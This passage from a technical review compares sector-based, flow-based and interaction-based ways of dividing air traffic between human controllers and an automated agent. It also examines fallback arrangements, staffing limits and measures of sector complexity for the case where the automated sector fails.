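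Under interaction-based allocation, the human controlled the Amsterdam arrivals and brought them down earlier. So the eight alarms are mostly the same encounter repeated for different people, and they are better evidence of the effect of an agent not knowing the letter of agreement than of the effect of allocating flights by stream. If the same agent had been in charge of a whole sector, it would have controlled both aircraft and could have kept them apart, but it would still have delivered the Amsterdam arrivals to the next sector later than agreed.

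### Workload, distance and preference

The controllers reported a significantly higher workload under flow-based allocation only in the last five minutes, and there are two other possible explanations for that difference. A group of climbing flights from London had just arrived, and the flow-based rule gave them all to the human controller, who then had 63% of the traffic, compared with 46% under the interaction-based rule. The workload difference also came entirely from the seven controllers who had done the flow-based run first, when the agent was still new to them. De Rooij left these five minutes out of most of the other comparisons and accepts the workload result only conditionally.

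Controllers found interaction-based allocation easier than flow-based allocation, even though they issued more level clearances under it (41 on average, compared with 33). De Rooij suggests that level clearances are routine and add little effort, while working around an unfamiliar agent adds a lot. Each clearance would have taken more effort if controllers had needed to give it by radio.

The choice of rule made almost no difference to the total distance flown, which was about 13,400 miles per run. For nine controllers the total was 4 miles shorter on average under interaction-based allocation, and for the other five it was 3 miles longer. Who controlled a flight mattered more. Some flights were assigned to the agent under one rule and to the human under the other. These flew at least half a mile further under human control in 109 cases, and at least half a mile less in only 18. The agent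 tended to issue direct routes sooner, and controllers sometimes had to steer their own flights around the agent's.

Nine of the fourteen participants preferred interaction-based allocation, two preferred flow-based allocation and three had no preference. Five strongly disliked the flow-based rule, while nobody strongly disliked the interaction-based one. Most saw no difference in safety between the two. Several considered a situation either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between, and they regarded some of the agent's clearances under both rules as unsafe.

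Eye-tracking supports the idea that interaction-based allocation keeps the two agents' work further apart. Under that rule, the areas that controllers viewed most had more overlap with the human-controlled traffic and less with the automated traffic. Labels and aircraft often overlapped on the screen, so de Rooij could not establish whether controllers looked at individual automated flights less often.

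One controller commented that they had "a lot of trust in the automation between the blue flights" (the automated ones), but felt that the computer often ignored the flights under human control. Controllers wanted to be able to nudge the agent, for instance to start a planned descent early when that was the easiest way to resolve a mixed conflict. Almost all the controllers in the Delft experiments said they should always be able to take over a flight. A centre could allow this fairly easily in a shared sector, but a controller working beside an automated sector would be asking to take over an aircraft in airspace assigned to the agent.

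The experiment probably shows interaction-based allocation at its best, because de Rooij worked out the assignments beforehand from a complete set of flight plans. In operation, a computer would have to work them out continuously as plans changed. He tested a single traffic sample with no wind, and participants had ten minutes of training. He did no runs without automation or with the airspace divided by sector.

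### Equipped and unequipped aircraft

American researchers have studied a related question, which arises because only some aircraft carry equipment that lets automation control them. Planners had to decide whether to mix equipped and unequipped aircraft or reserve airspace for the equipped ones. Reserved airspace is simpler to run because every aircraft in it follows the same procedures. But it excludes unequipped aircraft and may leave capacity unused, particularly when storms force flights to change route. The problem can last a long time because, as Pina (2007) notes in *Cognitive and Operational Implications of Non-Homogeneous Aircraft Equipage for Aviation System Transformation*, airlines adopt new capabilities at different rates.

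The most detailed numbers come from a NASA simulation by Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues, in *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*. Two controllers and two operations supervisors took turns at a sector from the Kansas City centre, where about 90% of flights were level, and one from the Indianapolis centre, where about 80% were. In each 45-minute run, the number of human-controlled flights rose from about 5 to 20, while the number of automated flights stayed at 0, 15, 30 or 45. The automation separated its own flights from each other. The controller resolved conflicts between automated and human-controlled flights, moving the human-controlled aircraft if possible. When the workload became too high, an assistant turned away further human-controlled flights.

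Each cell below gives the number for the Kansas City sector first, then the Indianapolis sector. Conflicts and losses of separation are averages per run, and the losses include only those with at least one human-controlled aircraft. The last column gives the average of participants' and assistants' estimates of how many human-controlled flights one person could safely manage.

| Automated flights | Mixed conflicts | Conflicts between human-controlled flights | Losses of separation | Human-controlled flights judged safe |
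|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 17 |
| 15 | 14 / 14 | 10 / 7 | 0.75 / 0 | 16 / 15 |
| 30 | 22 / 26 | 11 / 7 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 13 / 11 |
| 45 | 31 / 45 | 10 / 7 | 1 / 2 | 10 / 9 |

If aircraft are mixed at random, the number of mixed pairs is the number of human-controlled flights multiplied by the number of automated ones. Tripling the automated flights should then triple the mixed conflicts. Mixed conflicts rose from 14 to 45 in the Indianapolis sector, about as predicted, but only roughly doubled in the Kansas City sector. The automation handled conflicts between its own flights, but the controller had new work when automated flights conflicted with human-controlled ones.

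The last column can support either design. With 45 automated flights around them, controllers could safely manage only about 10 of their own instead of 17, but the sector then held about 55 aircraft, more than three times as many as one person could handle alone. If a centre could separate the two groups into different airspace, each controller might again manage 17 flights. However, traffic does not naturally divide that way, and rerouted flights would have to travel farther.

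Kopardekar and colleagues conclude that strict separation is unnecessary and could waste capacity, as long as a centre limits the number of human-controlled aircraft it admits. Their results show that mixing can work up to a limit, but not that it works better than separation, because every run with automated traffic was mixed.

### Tests that included separation

Dutch free-flight studies by Hoekstra and colleagues (2000), which Kopardekar and colleagues review, came closer to a direct comparison. They tested one fully mixed design and two in which the airspace structure partly separated equipped from unequipped aircraft. Pilots preferred the mixed design, and it needed fewer avoiding manoeuvres, probably because ground-based control looked further ahead for conflicts involving unequipped aircraft and moved those aircraft early. The studies examined the problem from the cockpit, so they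 do not show what a controller beside separated airspace would experience.

A small experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests the opposite. Major and Hansman (2004), in *Human-Centered Systems Analysis of Mixed Equipage in Oceanic Air Traffic Control*, gave nine trainee controllers three short scenarios of ocean traffic. In the first, every aircraft was equipped to report its position often and needed 20 miles of separation. In the second, every aircraft was unequipped, reported rarely and needed 50 miles. The third had equal numbers of each. The trainees found the mixed traffic significantly harder than the fully equipped traffic, but also found the fully unequipped traffic hard. Major and Hansman report that mixing reduced the controllers' awareness and some of the equipped aircraft's advantage, and they suggest separating the groups by altitude or by area.

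One person controlled all the aircraft in each of these scenarios, and the difficulty came from applying two sets of rules at once. The experiment therefore supports giving a controller uniform traffic, as sector allocation would. It did not test the handovers that sector allocation would involve, because neither uniform scenario had a boundary with different traffic on the other side.

Two other experiments reviewed by Kopardekar and colleagues suggest that who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart may matter more than whether the agents share airspace. Both experiments mixed ordinary flights with aircraft whose crews could choose their own paths. Corker and colleagues (2000) kept controllers responsible for separating all the aircraft. Workload was highest when the number of self-directing aircraft was highest, apparently because controllers struggled to work out what the crews intended.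 Doble and colleagues (2005) made the self-directing aircraft responsible for avoiding all other traffic. The peak number of self-directing aircraft more than tripled in places, for example from 8 to 28, with little or no effect on controllers' workload.

A mixed design might gain much of the clarity expected of separate sectors if the automated agent always had to move its own flight when it conflicted with one under human control. De Rooij and colleagues list this option but warn that moving only one particular aircraft can mean a longer detour. The experiment over Brussels used the opposite rule, with the human solving every mixed conflict, which may have made mixed allocation look more troublesome than it has to be.

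### Sector, flow-based and interaction-based allocation compared

No published study appears to have compared sector allocation with mixed allocation with a human controlling one sector and an automated agent controlling the adjacent one. In the table, "measured" means a result from an experiment, "argued" means a reason researchers have given, and "inferred" means a conclusion drawn from other designs or from how the allocation works.

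| | Sector allocation | Flow-based allocation | Interaction-based allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed conflicts | Limited to flights near the boundary (inferred) | Possible anywhere, and most pairs checked over Brussels were mixed (measured) | Possible anywhere, but fewer of the pairs checked were mixed (measured) |
| Handovers between agents | One for every flight that crosses the boundary (inferred) | Few, if a stream keeps the same type of agent from sector to sector (inferred) | Few at first, more if flights change agent as their interactions change (inferred) |
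| Workload balance | Follows the traffic in each sector, with no way to move single flights (inferred) | Adjustable, but the human share rose from 48% to 63% when a group of climbing flights arrived (measured) | Adjustable, and the human share stayed at about 45% in the same traffic (measured) |
| Engagement | The controller does the whole job in one sector and none of it in the next (inferred) | The controller keeps most climbs and descents and loses most level flights (argued) | The controller's gaze stays closer to the human-controlled traffic (measured) |
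| Clarity of responsibility | An aircraft's position shows who controls it, except around a handover (argued) | The controller needs a label or colour, but can learn the rule (inferred) | The controller needs a label or colour, because position and route do not reveal the agent (inferred) |
| Ease of approval | One known block of airspace, but the agent must cope with every flight in it (inferred) | Difficult streams can stay with the human, but the agent must work around human-controlled traffic (inferred) | Difficult flights can stay with the human, but the program that assigns flights needs approval too (inferred) |
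| What must be predicted to assign a flight | Nothing beyond the sector it will enter (inferred) | Its route and its entry and exit levels, which are in the flight plan (argued) | The paths of all nearby flights several minutes ahead (argued) |

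## What happens when the automated sector fails or meets a case it cannot handle?

An automated sector needs a fallback, an arrangement for controlling its traffic when the agent fails or reaches the limits of what it is approved to handle. The Delft experiments offer little guidance on this because de Rooij assumed that the automation would always work. Most of the evidence comes from other automated systems and today's control centres.

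*Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004) draws on earlier research and interviews with thirty staff at European control centres to describe failures ranging from wrong output to a complete loss of function. An agent that is working as designed can also meet a storm or an emergency that its designers left to people. The table sets out who would probably notice each problem and how long they would have. Its entries are inferences, since nobody appears to have measured these times for an automated sector.

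| What goes wrong | Who notices | Who takes over | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Technical staff and neighbouring controllers, almost at once | Neighbouring or standby controllers | Until the first unresolved conflict, perhaps a few minutes |
| The agent keeps running but makes wrong decisions | A separate monitoring system, a crew or a neighbour, and possibly nobody | Whoever receives the alarm | About two minutes if only the short-term alarm catches the error |
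| A storm blocks part of the sector | The agent or a supervisor, from the forecast | A standby controller, after a briefing | Often long enough to reduce the traffic first |
| A crew has an emergency, loses radio contact or does not comply | The crew or the agent | A person who can speak to the crew | Seconds to a few minutes |
| The next sector is overloaded | The controller there, and the agent when its proposals go unanswered | The agent, by holding flights back | Several minutes, as flights build up |

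### When the agent stops

In 2007, a truck hit a pole carrying telephone lines and shut down communications at the Memphis control centre in the United States while about 200 aircraft were in its airspace. Edwards and Lee (2017) report in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations* that the controllers had no local procedure for such an emergency and used their own mobile phones to keep the traffic safe. They already knew the traffic, which must have helped. If an automated agent stopped, the people taking over would first have to find out what each aircraft was doing.

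The time they had for this would depend on how far ahead the agent had resolved conflicts. By the formula of Welch and colleagues, about seven pairs of aircraft an hour would lose separation in one of the square sectors described earlier if it held 12 aircraft and nobody acted. If these pairs occur at random and the agent has resolved none of them in advance, the chance that at least one loses separation is 21% within two minutes and 44% within five.

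The Delft agent looked eight minutes ahead. An agent that had already resolved every conflict in that period would leave controllers more time. But more than one flight a minute enters the square sector, and nobody would have checked the newest arrivals against the traffic already inside.

The people taking over would also have to reach the crews, who would be on the agent's frequency or data link. Calling each of 12 aircraft for ten seconds would take two minutes. Homola and colleagues describe outgoing controllers briefing incoming ones at shift changes in NASA's simulation. An agent that has crashed cannot brief anyone, so a separate computer would need to store its latest clearances and the exit conditions it had agreed.

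### Wrong decisions that nobody notices

An agent that keeps issuing bad clearances is harder to detect than one that stops working, because the sector still looks normal from outside. Shorrock and Straeter point out that software can do exactly what its specification requires and still lead to an accident. Parts that each work as intended can also combine to create a hazard.

A small error in the data may be enough to make an automated sector fail. In an example from Edwards and Lee, an MD-82 airliner is 10% heavier than the computer assumes, so it finishes its climb 16 miles later than predicted. An agent with the wrong weight could send another flight through a level that it predicted the MD-82 would already have left. Both clearances would be correct according to the agent's predictions until the MD-82 was visibly behind its predicted climb.

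A National Research Council panel wrote in *Flight to the Future* (1997) that automation was far from being able to detect its own failures, and that people were expected to step in. Software has improved enormously since then, but an agent that issues clearances using the wrong aircraft weight will still find nothing wrong with them if it checks them against the same weight. De Rooij recommends that the automation monitor itself and alert a controller when it malfunctions. Self-monitoring would catch a software crash or an impossible value more easily than a plausible mistake.

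Without a separate check, the first warning might be the short-term alarm, about two minutes before the loss of separation. Whoever received it would not be familiar with either aircraft and might be unable to talk to either crew. Neighbouring controllers could notice a problem sooner if flights reached them at the wrong levels, but a mistake in the middle of the sector would not give them that clue.

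### Storms, emergencies and aircraft that do not comply

Forecasts usually give people time to prepare for bad weather, but an emergency can begin without warning. Edwards and Lee consider this difference critical because people who see a problem coming can adapt with little disruption.

In NASA's simulation, a flight's label showed how many minutes the flight was from a storm. For conflicts between aircraft, the automation began looking for a solution ten minutes before the predicted loss of separation, and a box beside the pair turned yellow if the controller had to act instead. The controller therefore had at most ten minutes to resolve one conflict in a sector he or she was already supervising. A controller from a neighbouring sector who had not been following the traffic would need longer.

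An automated agent facing a storm should request a human controller's help while there is still room to move aircraft. If it waited until it had no solutions left, the controller would take over when the traffic was hardest to manage. A centre could set the point for requesting help by how much usable airspace the forecast leaves, and start reducing traffic before the agent reaches that point.

In an emergency, a crew may have to descend immediately through altitudes that other aircraft are using. A person would probably have to talk to the crew, but the agent could move the other aircraft out of the way faster than a controller who had just started looking at the sector. The human and the agent would then share the sector. Because human intervention returns the automation to Level 3, someone would also have to supervise the flights the agent still controlled.

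De Rooij notes that international guidance currently rules out data link for urgent, short-term instructions because it is slower than voice. An agent that can only send text messages by data link would therefore also need a voice radio for the most urgent cases. If it could not reach a crew by either route, it could only keep other flights away from wherever that aircraft might go.

The experiment over Brussels included an unplanned case of an aircraft not complying. In the flow-based runs, one automated flight did not carry out a climb that the agent had instructed, and a yellow warning appeared in its label. De Rooij did not measure the controllers' responses, but most seemed surprised and did not immediately understand whether the automation, the pilot or the simulator was at fault. These controllers were already working in that airspace, so a controller in the next sector would have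 even less information about the cause.

Problems can also occur together. In a separate presentation, Edwards and Lee report that the causes of such breakdowns interact and have compound effects on the whole system. For example, a storm might leave the agent just enough room for its traffic, but there might no longer be enough if an aircraft in the sector then had an emergency. A centre that approved the agent for storms and emergencies separately would not have shown that the agent could handle both at once.

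### Overload from the next sector

An automated sector can get into trouble even when its software and all its aircraft are working normally, because an overloaded neighbouring sector may refuse to accept its flights.

With human sectors on all four sides, about 17 flights an hour leave the square sector through each side. If one neighbour stopped accepting flights and the agent held them all, its traffic would grow from 12 aircraft to 18 in about 20 minutes. The agent might manage that easily, but it could be approaching its approved limit. It would then have to refuse incoming flights, which would pass the problem to the other neighbours.

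Edwards and Lee warn that trouble spreads quickly between systems that depend closely on each other, sometimes before anyone understands what is happening. A centre could slow the spread by having the agent report unanswered proposals and growing queues to a traffic manager. It could also keep the agent's normal traffic well below its limit, leaving it room to hold flights for a busy neighbouring sector.

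### How many flights could the neighbours absorb?

The following calculation is an original illustration. When Maastricht combines all of its Brussels sectors, for example at night, de Rooij reports that one controller may handle up to 20 flights for sustained periods and 24 at peak moments. Suppose that k neighbouring controllers have to absorb all the traffic of a failed automated sector at once. If the automated sector has a flights and each neighbour already has h, then

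kh + a ≤ 24k, or h ≤ 24 − a ÷ k.

The table shows the largest number of flights that each neighbour could have when the agent fails.

| Flights in the automated sector | One neighbour | Two neighbours | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| 24 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| 40 | Impossible | 4 | 14 |

The total in each column cannot exceed 24k, which is 24 flights with one neighbour, 48 with two and 96 with four. The agent can relieve people of work on an ordinary day, but it adds no capacity beyond what the people on duty could handle at their peak. By the same limit, five sectors with a controller in each could handle 120 flights at peak. Automating one of them and relying on the other four as backup lowers the safe total to 96 and requires one fewer controller.

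Even 96 is probably too high, because the limit of 24 applies only at peak moments and to controllers who accept flights one after another in airspace they know. If the outage continued, the total would have to fall to 80. Both totals hold only if the traffic divides evenly among the four neighbours, and a storm or a busy route could leave most of it beside one of them.

Controllers need spare capacity to take over the agent's traffic if it fails, which conflicts with one of the main attractions of automation. De Rooij writes that because Maastricht's ARGOS system reduces workload, centres could have the same number of staff work larger or busier sectors. Those staff would then have less capacity to take over the agent's traffic. Edwards and Lee call a system brittle when controllers routinely have more aircraft than they could handle without the automation, because nobody can then recover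 from a failure. Traffic in NASA's simulated sectors would have been well above that level.

### Standby controllers

A centre could keep additional controllers ready to take over. Each one raises the ceiling by 24 flights, so one standby controller for the automated sector would bring the five-sector example back to 120, but would also cancel the saving in staff.

Several automated sectors could share one standby controller if they never failed together. But if they ran the same software, one fault could stop them all. If four sectors with 12 flights each failed at once, the standby controller would have 48 flights to handle, twice the peak limit.

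A controller who waits all day for a failure may also perform less well when it comes. Edwards and Lee cite an analysis of 301 incident reports in which irregularities were most frequent at low or moderate workload. This may partly be because controllers spend much of their time at those workloads, but it is a reason to give standby controllers other traffic to work on. If they were needed, a colleague would have to take over that traffic at short notice.

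### Letting the sector empty

The neighbours could stop sending flights into the failed sector. In the square sector, with aircraft flying straight at 450 knots, about seven of the 12 flights would still be inside after five minutes and about three after ten. Meanwhile, the neighbours would have to keep the flights they had been about to send, about six in the first five minutes. Total traffic would fall only once centres further away slowed the flow or airports held departures.

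Stopping the inflow would help more if the aircraft already inside the sector could safely continue without further instructions. In an article in Tech Briefs, the NASA researcher Russell Paielli proposes assigning each aircraft a trajectory that it must follow, instead of predicting where it will go. Crews would already have their instructions, so traffic would stay free of conflicts for at least several minutes even if every ground system and all communications failed.

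The Delft agent did something similar for climbs and descents in the Brussels experiment. It cleared a flight only to a level that it predicted would be free of conflicts for eight minutes, and issued the next clearance when the aircraft was within 3,000 feet of that level. If the agent had stopped, each flight would have levelled off where its last clearance ended. This did not guarantee eight safe minutes for the whole sector, because a flight could change direction along its route and the human could issue new clearances nearby.

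Together, the two measures would make the takeover much easier. If the 12 aircraft could continue safely for ten minutes and no more entered, only about three would still need attention in the failed sector by then. The others would have reached the neighbours one by one, on exit conditions that both sides had already agreed. The limit of 24k would still apply, but the neighbours would not have to learn all the traffic at once.

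Keeping every path clear for ten minutes takes more airspace than keeping it clear for two, so some flights would climb later or take longer routes every day to guard against a rare failure. The protection would work only if the agent accounted for flights arriving from human sectors and the aircraft did as instructed.

### A second system

Engineers often protect a critical computer by adding a second one that can take over. Shorrock and Straeter warn that backup systems can fail from the same cause as the primary system. Two copies of an agent would both use the wrong weight for the MD-82, and a flight plan that crashed one copy could crash the other.

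A separate monitoring system avoids some of this by doing a simpler job in a different way. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* describes two layers of protection. The first finds and resolves conflicts well in advance. The second handles conflicts that the first cannot resolve or detects less than two minutes before loss of separation. Such late detection probably means that the first layer has failed or that an aircraft has left its planned path, so the second layer should be independent of the first.

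The system proposed for this role is NASA's Tactical Separation-Assisted Flight Environment (TSAFE). Paielli and Bach's *TSAFE Interface Control Document V 2.0* describes it as a research prototype for alerting controllers. *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace* describes a related prototype that warns controllers of conflicts near airports, where complicated procedures make useful alerts harder to produce. Both prototypes support people who are already controlling the traffic. In an automated sector, the alert would have to reach somebody who could act within two minutes, or the monitoring system would have to instruct the aircraft itself.

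The emergency turns in NASA's simulation show that such instructions can themselves contribute to losses of separation. Two systems can also give crews contradictory instructions. Edwards and Lee attribute the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany, partly to automation that gave conflicting advice. A centre would therefore have to decide which system takes priority, and make the agent stop instructing any aircraft that the monitor had taken over.

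After a collision has been prevented, somebody still has to guide the aircraft out of the sector. A simple backup agent could refuse new flights, stop issuing direct routes and lead the remaining aircraft to their exits at safe levels. This would be graceful degradation, in which a system responds to a failure by doing less instead of stopping altogether. Edwards and Lee's review lists lower-performance backups, external monitors and physical separation between systems among the recognised safeguards.

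Designers would need to consider the backup's limits as carefully as the agent's. Edwards and Lee also report the argument that automation must not cut out in conditions beyond a human's abilities. Their example is an autopilot that disconnects when it meets a situation it cannot process, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that may already be uncontrollable. For the same reason, an agent handling 40 flights should not switch itself off and hand them all to one person when a storm exceeds its limits.

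### Why the controller next door may be a poor fallback

Neighbouring controllers are an obvious choice to take over because they are already at work and practised in controlling traffic, but they would not have followed the automated sector's flights. Edwards and Lee explain that a controller who has been out of the loop must first build a picture of the traffic, then find the problems and then form a plan. Except for flights near the boundary, all the failed sector's traffic would be unfamiliar to the neighbouring controllers, and unfamiliar flights slowed controllers down in de Rooij's experiment with still pictures.

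Controllers in the neighbouring sectors would also have to keep handling their own traffic. Edwards and Lee cite research in which controllers under heavy load spent less time on each aircraft, which may have contributed to errors. A takeover could therefore reduce safety in the human sectors as well as in the failed one.

Experiments on takeovers have mostly tested people who were supervising the automation when it failed. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder asked eight participants to monitor a fully automated system in a simplified simulation, with some questions along the way to make them think about the traffic. After high-level questions, participants' workload rose significantly less when the automation failed, but the questions did not clearly make the traffic safer or manual control more efficient. Such questions might help a standby controller stay prepared,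 but a controller already running a neighbouring sector would have little attention to spare for them.

Experiencing one automation failure may not prepare people for the next. The psychologist Arathi Sethumadhavan told General Aviation News about a study in which participants worked with different levels of automation that failed twice. Sethumadhavan expected the first failure to make them more cautious, but those with more automation were still less aware of the traffic and slower to detect the second failure. A centre should therefore not rely on a few early failures to teach its staff to be vigilant.

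Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022) investigated whether workload, fatigue and trust predict how quickly and accurately people detect conflicts after automation fails. If so, a centre could use these measures to check whether neighbouring controllers are fit to take over, and reduce the traffic if they are not. This would be more useful for a planned handover before a storm than for a sudden outage.

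None of these experiments quite matches a division by sector, in which the controller of a neighbouring sector would be in better practice than a supervisor but would know less about the failed sector. Nobody appears to have tested whether practice or knowledge of the sector matters more.

Local skills are harder to maintain than general ones. Controllers learn where traffic streams cross in a sector, how aircraft usually climb there and what controllers in neighbouring sectors expect. If an agent ran the sector every day, fewer and fewer people would have this experience, and new recruits might never get it. Shorrock and Straeter note that people in a backup role tend to become less reliable as the automation becomes more reliable, which would make the problem worse.

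Licensing also limits who can take over an automated sector. Maastricht's controllers hold licences for particular groups of sectors, and de Rooij notes that controllers train extensively for the sectors they work. A neighbouring controller in the same group might hold the right licence but have no recent practice in the automated sector. One in another group or centre might have neither. If controllers must have worked a sector recently to keep their licence for it, a sector that an agent always runs would eventually have no licensed human to take it over.

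A centre could have controllers work the automated sector for part of each week with the agent switched off, so that they keep their skills and a realistic idea of how much traffic they could take over. Simulator sessions could add practice with the storms and failures that rarely happen in real shifts. Both measures would use some of the staff time that the agent was supposed to save.

### Would mixed allocation be easier to recover from?

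Under mixed allocation, a controller is already working in the sector when the agent fails. That controller holds the right licence, works there regularly and has every aircraft on the screen. De Rooij suggests that controllers may be easier to bring back into the loop if they have been handling part of the traffic rather than only monitoring, though the experiments did not test this.

A controller can see an aircraft on the screen without keeping track of it, as the missed conflict in the first Delft experiment showed. After a failure, the controller would suddenly have to think about all the flights he or she had been ignoring. This might be harder under interaction-based allocation than under flow-based allocation, because the controller would have fewer reasons to look at the automated flights beforehand.

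The limit of 24 flights per controller applies here too. If the agent fails everywhere, k controllers who each share a sector with it can take no more than 24k flights in total. The advantage of mixed allocation is that each controller takes over the flights in his or her own sector, without redrawing boundaries or sending crews to new frequencies. But at the peak of the Brussels experiment, a failure would have left the controller with 35 flights, 11 over the limit.

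De Rooij recommends capping the total number of flights in a shared airspace because more flights mean more emergencies and pilot requests that could occur at the same time. Mixed allocation makes these problems easier to deal with if the controller can take back a single flight, as in the first Delft experiment. In an automated sector, even one aircraft in difficulty may require a person to intervene in airspace that nobody has been watching.

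Sector allocation works better when a fault affects only one sector. If the agent there failed, every other controller would still have their normal traffic, plus any flights they had to absorb. Under mixed allocation, if a centre used the same agent in every sector, a common fault would give every controller more traffic at once, and no one would have a colleague with spare capacity to help.

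## Which sectors could be automated, and could the allocation change during the day?

The easiest sector to automate would have mostly level traffic, few places where routes cross, and neighbours with enough spare capacity to take over. At Maastricht, 80% of flights climb or descend, according to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), slides by the centre's planners. The share varies widely between sectors, though. In the traffic samples that de Rooij used, level flights were the majority in Delta and Jever but a small minority over Belgium and Luxembourg.

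### What to look for in a sector

Fixed routes simplify an agent's job. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent designed for airspace in which every route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. Two aircraft meeting head-on can each move to the lane on its left, which puts them 7 miles apart. An agent that can choose any heading in steps of 5 degrees and any of 20 levels has 1,440 combinations for each aircraft. With three lanes and the same 20 levels, it has 60. Mallard has so far resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios, and fixed lanes give up some of the savings of free route airspace.

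The shape of the boundary between automated and human-controlled sectors matters because every flight that crosses it must be handed over from one to the other. *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013), a survey of programs that design sectors, lists constraints on their shape. A sector should be in one piece, its boundary should not be too jagged, and no flight should enter it more than once. A flight that left an automated sector and came back would be handed over four times instead of twice.

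Aircraft also need suitable equipment. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, by Peter Hendrickx, head of air traffic management development at Maastricht, outlines how the centre could check clearances sent by data link. A ground computer would compare a new level with the one selected in the cockpit, which the aircraft transmits. It would compare a new route with the path the aircraft reports it will fly. A centre would therefore need to know how many of a sector's flights can send this information and how many can receive text messages.

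### How researchers measure a sector's complexity

The number of aircraft is a crude guide to how difficult a sector is. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, proposed adding terms for the complexity of the traffic:

D = N + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

N is the number of aircraft. Each x is a feature of the traffic, such as the number of aircraft changing level, and each w is that feature's weight. Suppose each aircraft changing level adds 0.5 and each converging pair adds 1 (these weights are invented). A sector with 15 aircraft, one of them changing level, and one converging pair scores 16.5. A sector with 12 aircraft, ten of them changing level, and four converging pairs scores 21, so it is harder to control despite having fewer aircraft.

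Laudeman and colleagues found that statistically fitted weights predicted controllers' activity better than equal or subjective weights. Other measures that de Rooij reviews account for variation in heading and speed, the number of crossing points, and the time until aircraft are closest to each other.

A more recent approach counts the pairs of aircraft that a controller would have to watch or separate. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, forecast this number for London Middle Sector, which covers 21,500 to 30,500 feet, above the airspace serving London's airports. They divided the sector's routes into legs of 5 to 10 miles and used a year of traffic data to calculate how often two aircraft on any given pair of legs needed watching or separating. For a given future time, they estimated the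 probability that an aircraft would be on each leg, allowing for early and late arrivals. They then multiplied the probabilities for each pair of legs by that pair's historical rate and added up the results.

These forecasts had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual number of pairs 45 minutes ahead, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of the number of aircraft. The test covered ten hours of a single day, and it did not measure controllers' workload directly, because a program counted the actual pairs. The program was adapted from the filter that Kumbhar and colleagues had developed for Brussels. On 50 traffic pictures from London, the original filter scored 0.69 out of 1 for agreement with two controllers, and the adapted one scored 0.84. A centre would probably have to adjust such a measure for each sector it considered automating.

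Measures of a single flight's complexity are less mature. De Rooij's program predicted controllers' ratings poorly, but newer methods may do better. Henderson, Gould and colleagues trained a neural network on snapshots of London Middle Sector to predict how many clearances controllers would issue in the next ten minutes (*Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, 2025). They then removed one aircraft at a time and predicted again. If the prediction fell from eight to five, for example, the missing aircraft accounted for three clearances. They judged these scores by examining individual traffic situations, and intend the method for research and training, not for live control.

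Sectors are better understood than single flights, which is a modest argument for allocating by sector. A centre can choose a sector using months of records, and a few misjudged flights will hardly change the result, whereas a program that allocates single flights has to judge each one as it arrives. But De Rooij points out that such a program can err on the side of leaving flights with the human. Sector allocation lacks this safety margin because the agent has to handle every flight in the sector, including the hardest, and the sector's average complexity reveals little about that flight.

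### Two sectors compared

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment. The high sector, which lies above 35,000 feet, is invented. The feeder sector is modelled on London Middle, where most aircraft are climbing or descending, but the figures for its equipment and neighbouring sectors are assumptions. Both sectors have 16 flights at busy times, and each can score up to two points per criterion.

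| Criterion | High sector | Feeder sector |
|---|---|---|
| Level traffic | 2: 85% of flights stay level | 0: most flights climb or descend |
| Crossing streams | 1: two streams cross near the middle | 0: several climbing and descending streams cross |
| Boundaries | 2: nearly all flights enter and leave through the sides | 0: many flights enter or leave through the floor or ceiling |
| Data link | 2: 95% of aircraft have it | 1: 80% of aircraft have it |
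| Neighbours | 2: four, with 14 flights each and a fallback limit of 20 | 0: two, with 18 flights each and a fallback limit of 16 |
| Total | 9 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 |

Some criteria are essential, so a high total alone does not make a sector suitable for automation. If its neighbours could not take over, the high sector would still score 7, but automating it would be unsafe. Even if 95% of aircraft had data link, the sector would usually contain about one flight that the agent could not reach that way.

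The high sector is also where controllers need the least help, since level overflights already take little of their attention. The feeder sector might also be suitable for automation at three in the morning. With only three flights there and four in each neighbouring sector, those working the neighbouring sectors could easily take over, and aircraft would rarely meet where the streams cross. However, most of the flights would be climbing or descending.

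### All day or only at night?

Centres already change their sectors with demand. In the summer of 2019, the London centre regularly combined London Middle with another sector between 18:30 and 05:30, and one controller worked both. An agent could take over a sector on a similar timetable.

According to the 2019 slides, Maastricht's ARGOS project began with a wish to automate control between 01:00 and 03:00. Notes in the slides say that one reason to automate quiet traffic is that controllers perform worse when they have too little to do. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example of when the system could carry out its own solutions. De Rooij describes a planned final stage in which the automation would run an entire sector of basic traffic. No controller would monitor the sector or be responsible for it, but the automation could request supervision.

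If the agent always controlled the sector, everyone would know who was in control, but the agent would have to handle the busiest hour of the year, and controllers would lose their familiarity with the sector. If the agent controlled it only at night, the centre could approve the agent for light traffic alone, and controllers would stay in practice by working the sector during the day. The main drawback would be two switches a day, with a risk that somebody forgets who is in control. De Rooij describes a similar problem on the flight deck, called mode confusion, in which pilots lose track of what the automation is set to do.

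Automating a sector at night might not save any staff. Suppose two controllers have nine flights each at 02:00. An agent could take over one sector, with the remaining controller as the fallback, who would have 18 flights if the agent failed. But a controller who can handle 18 flights could have worked both sectors without the agent. On an ordinary night, the agent would just leave that controller with even less to do.

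### Switching between human and agent

There seems to be no published procedure for switching a whole sector, so the steps below are inferred from the systems described so far. A switch should happen when traffic is light and there are no unresolved issues, such as an emergency, an imminent conflict or a proposal the next sector hasn't answered.

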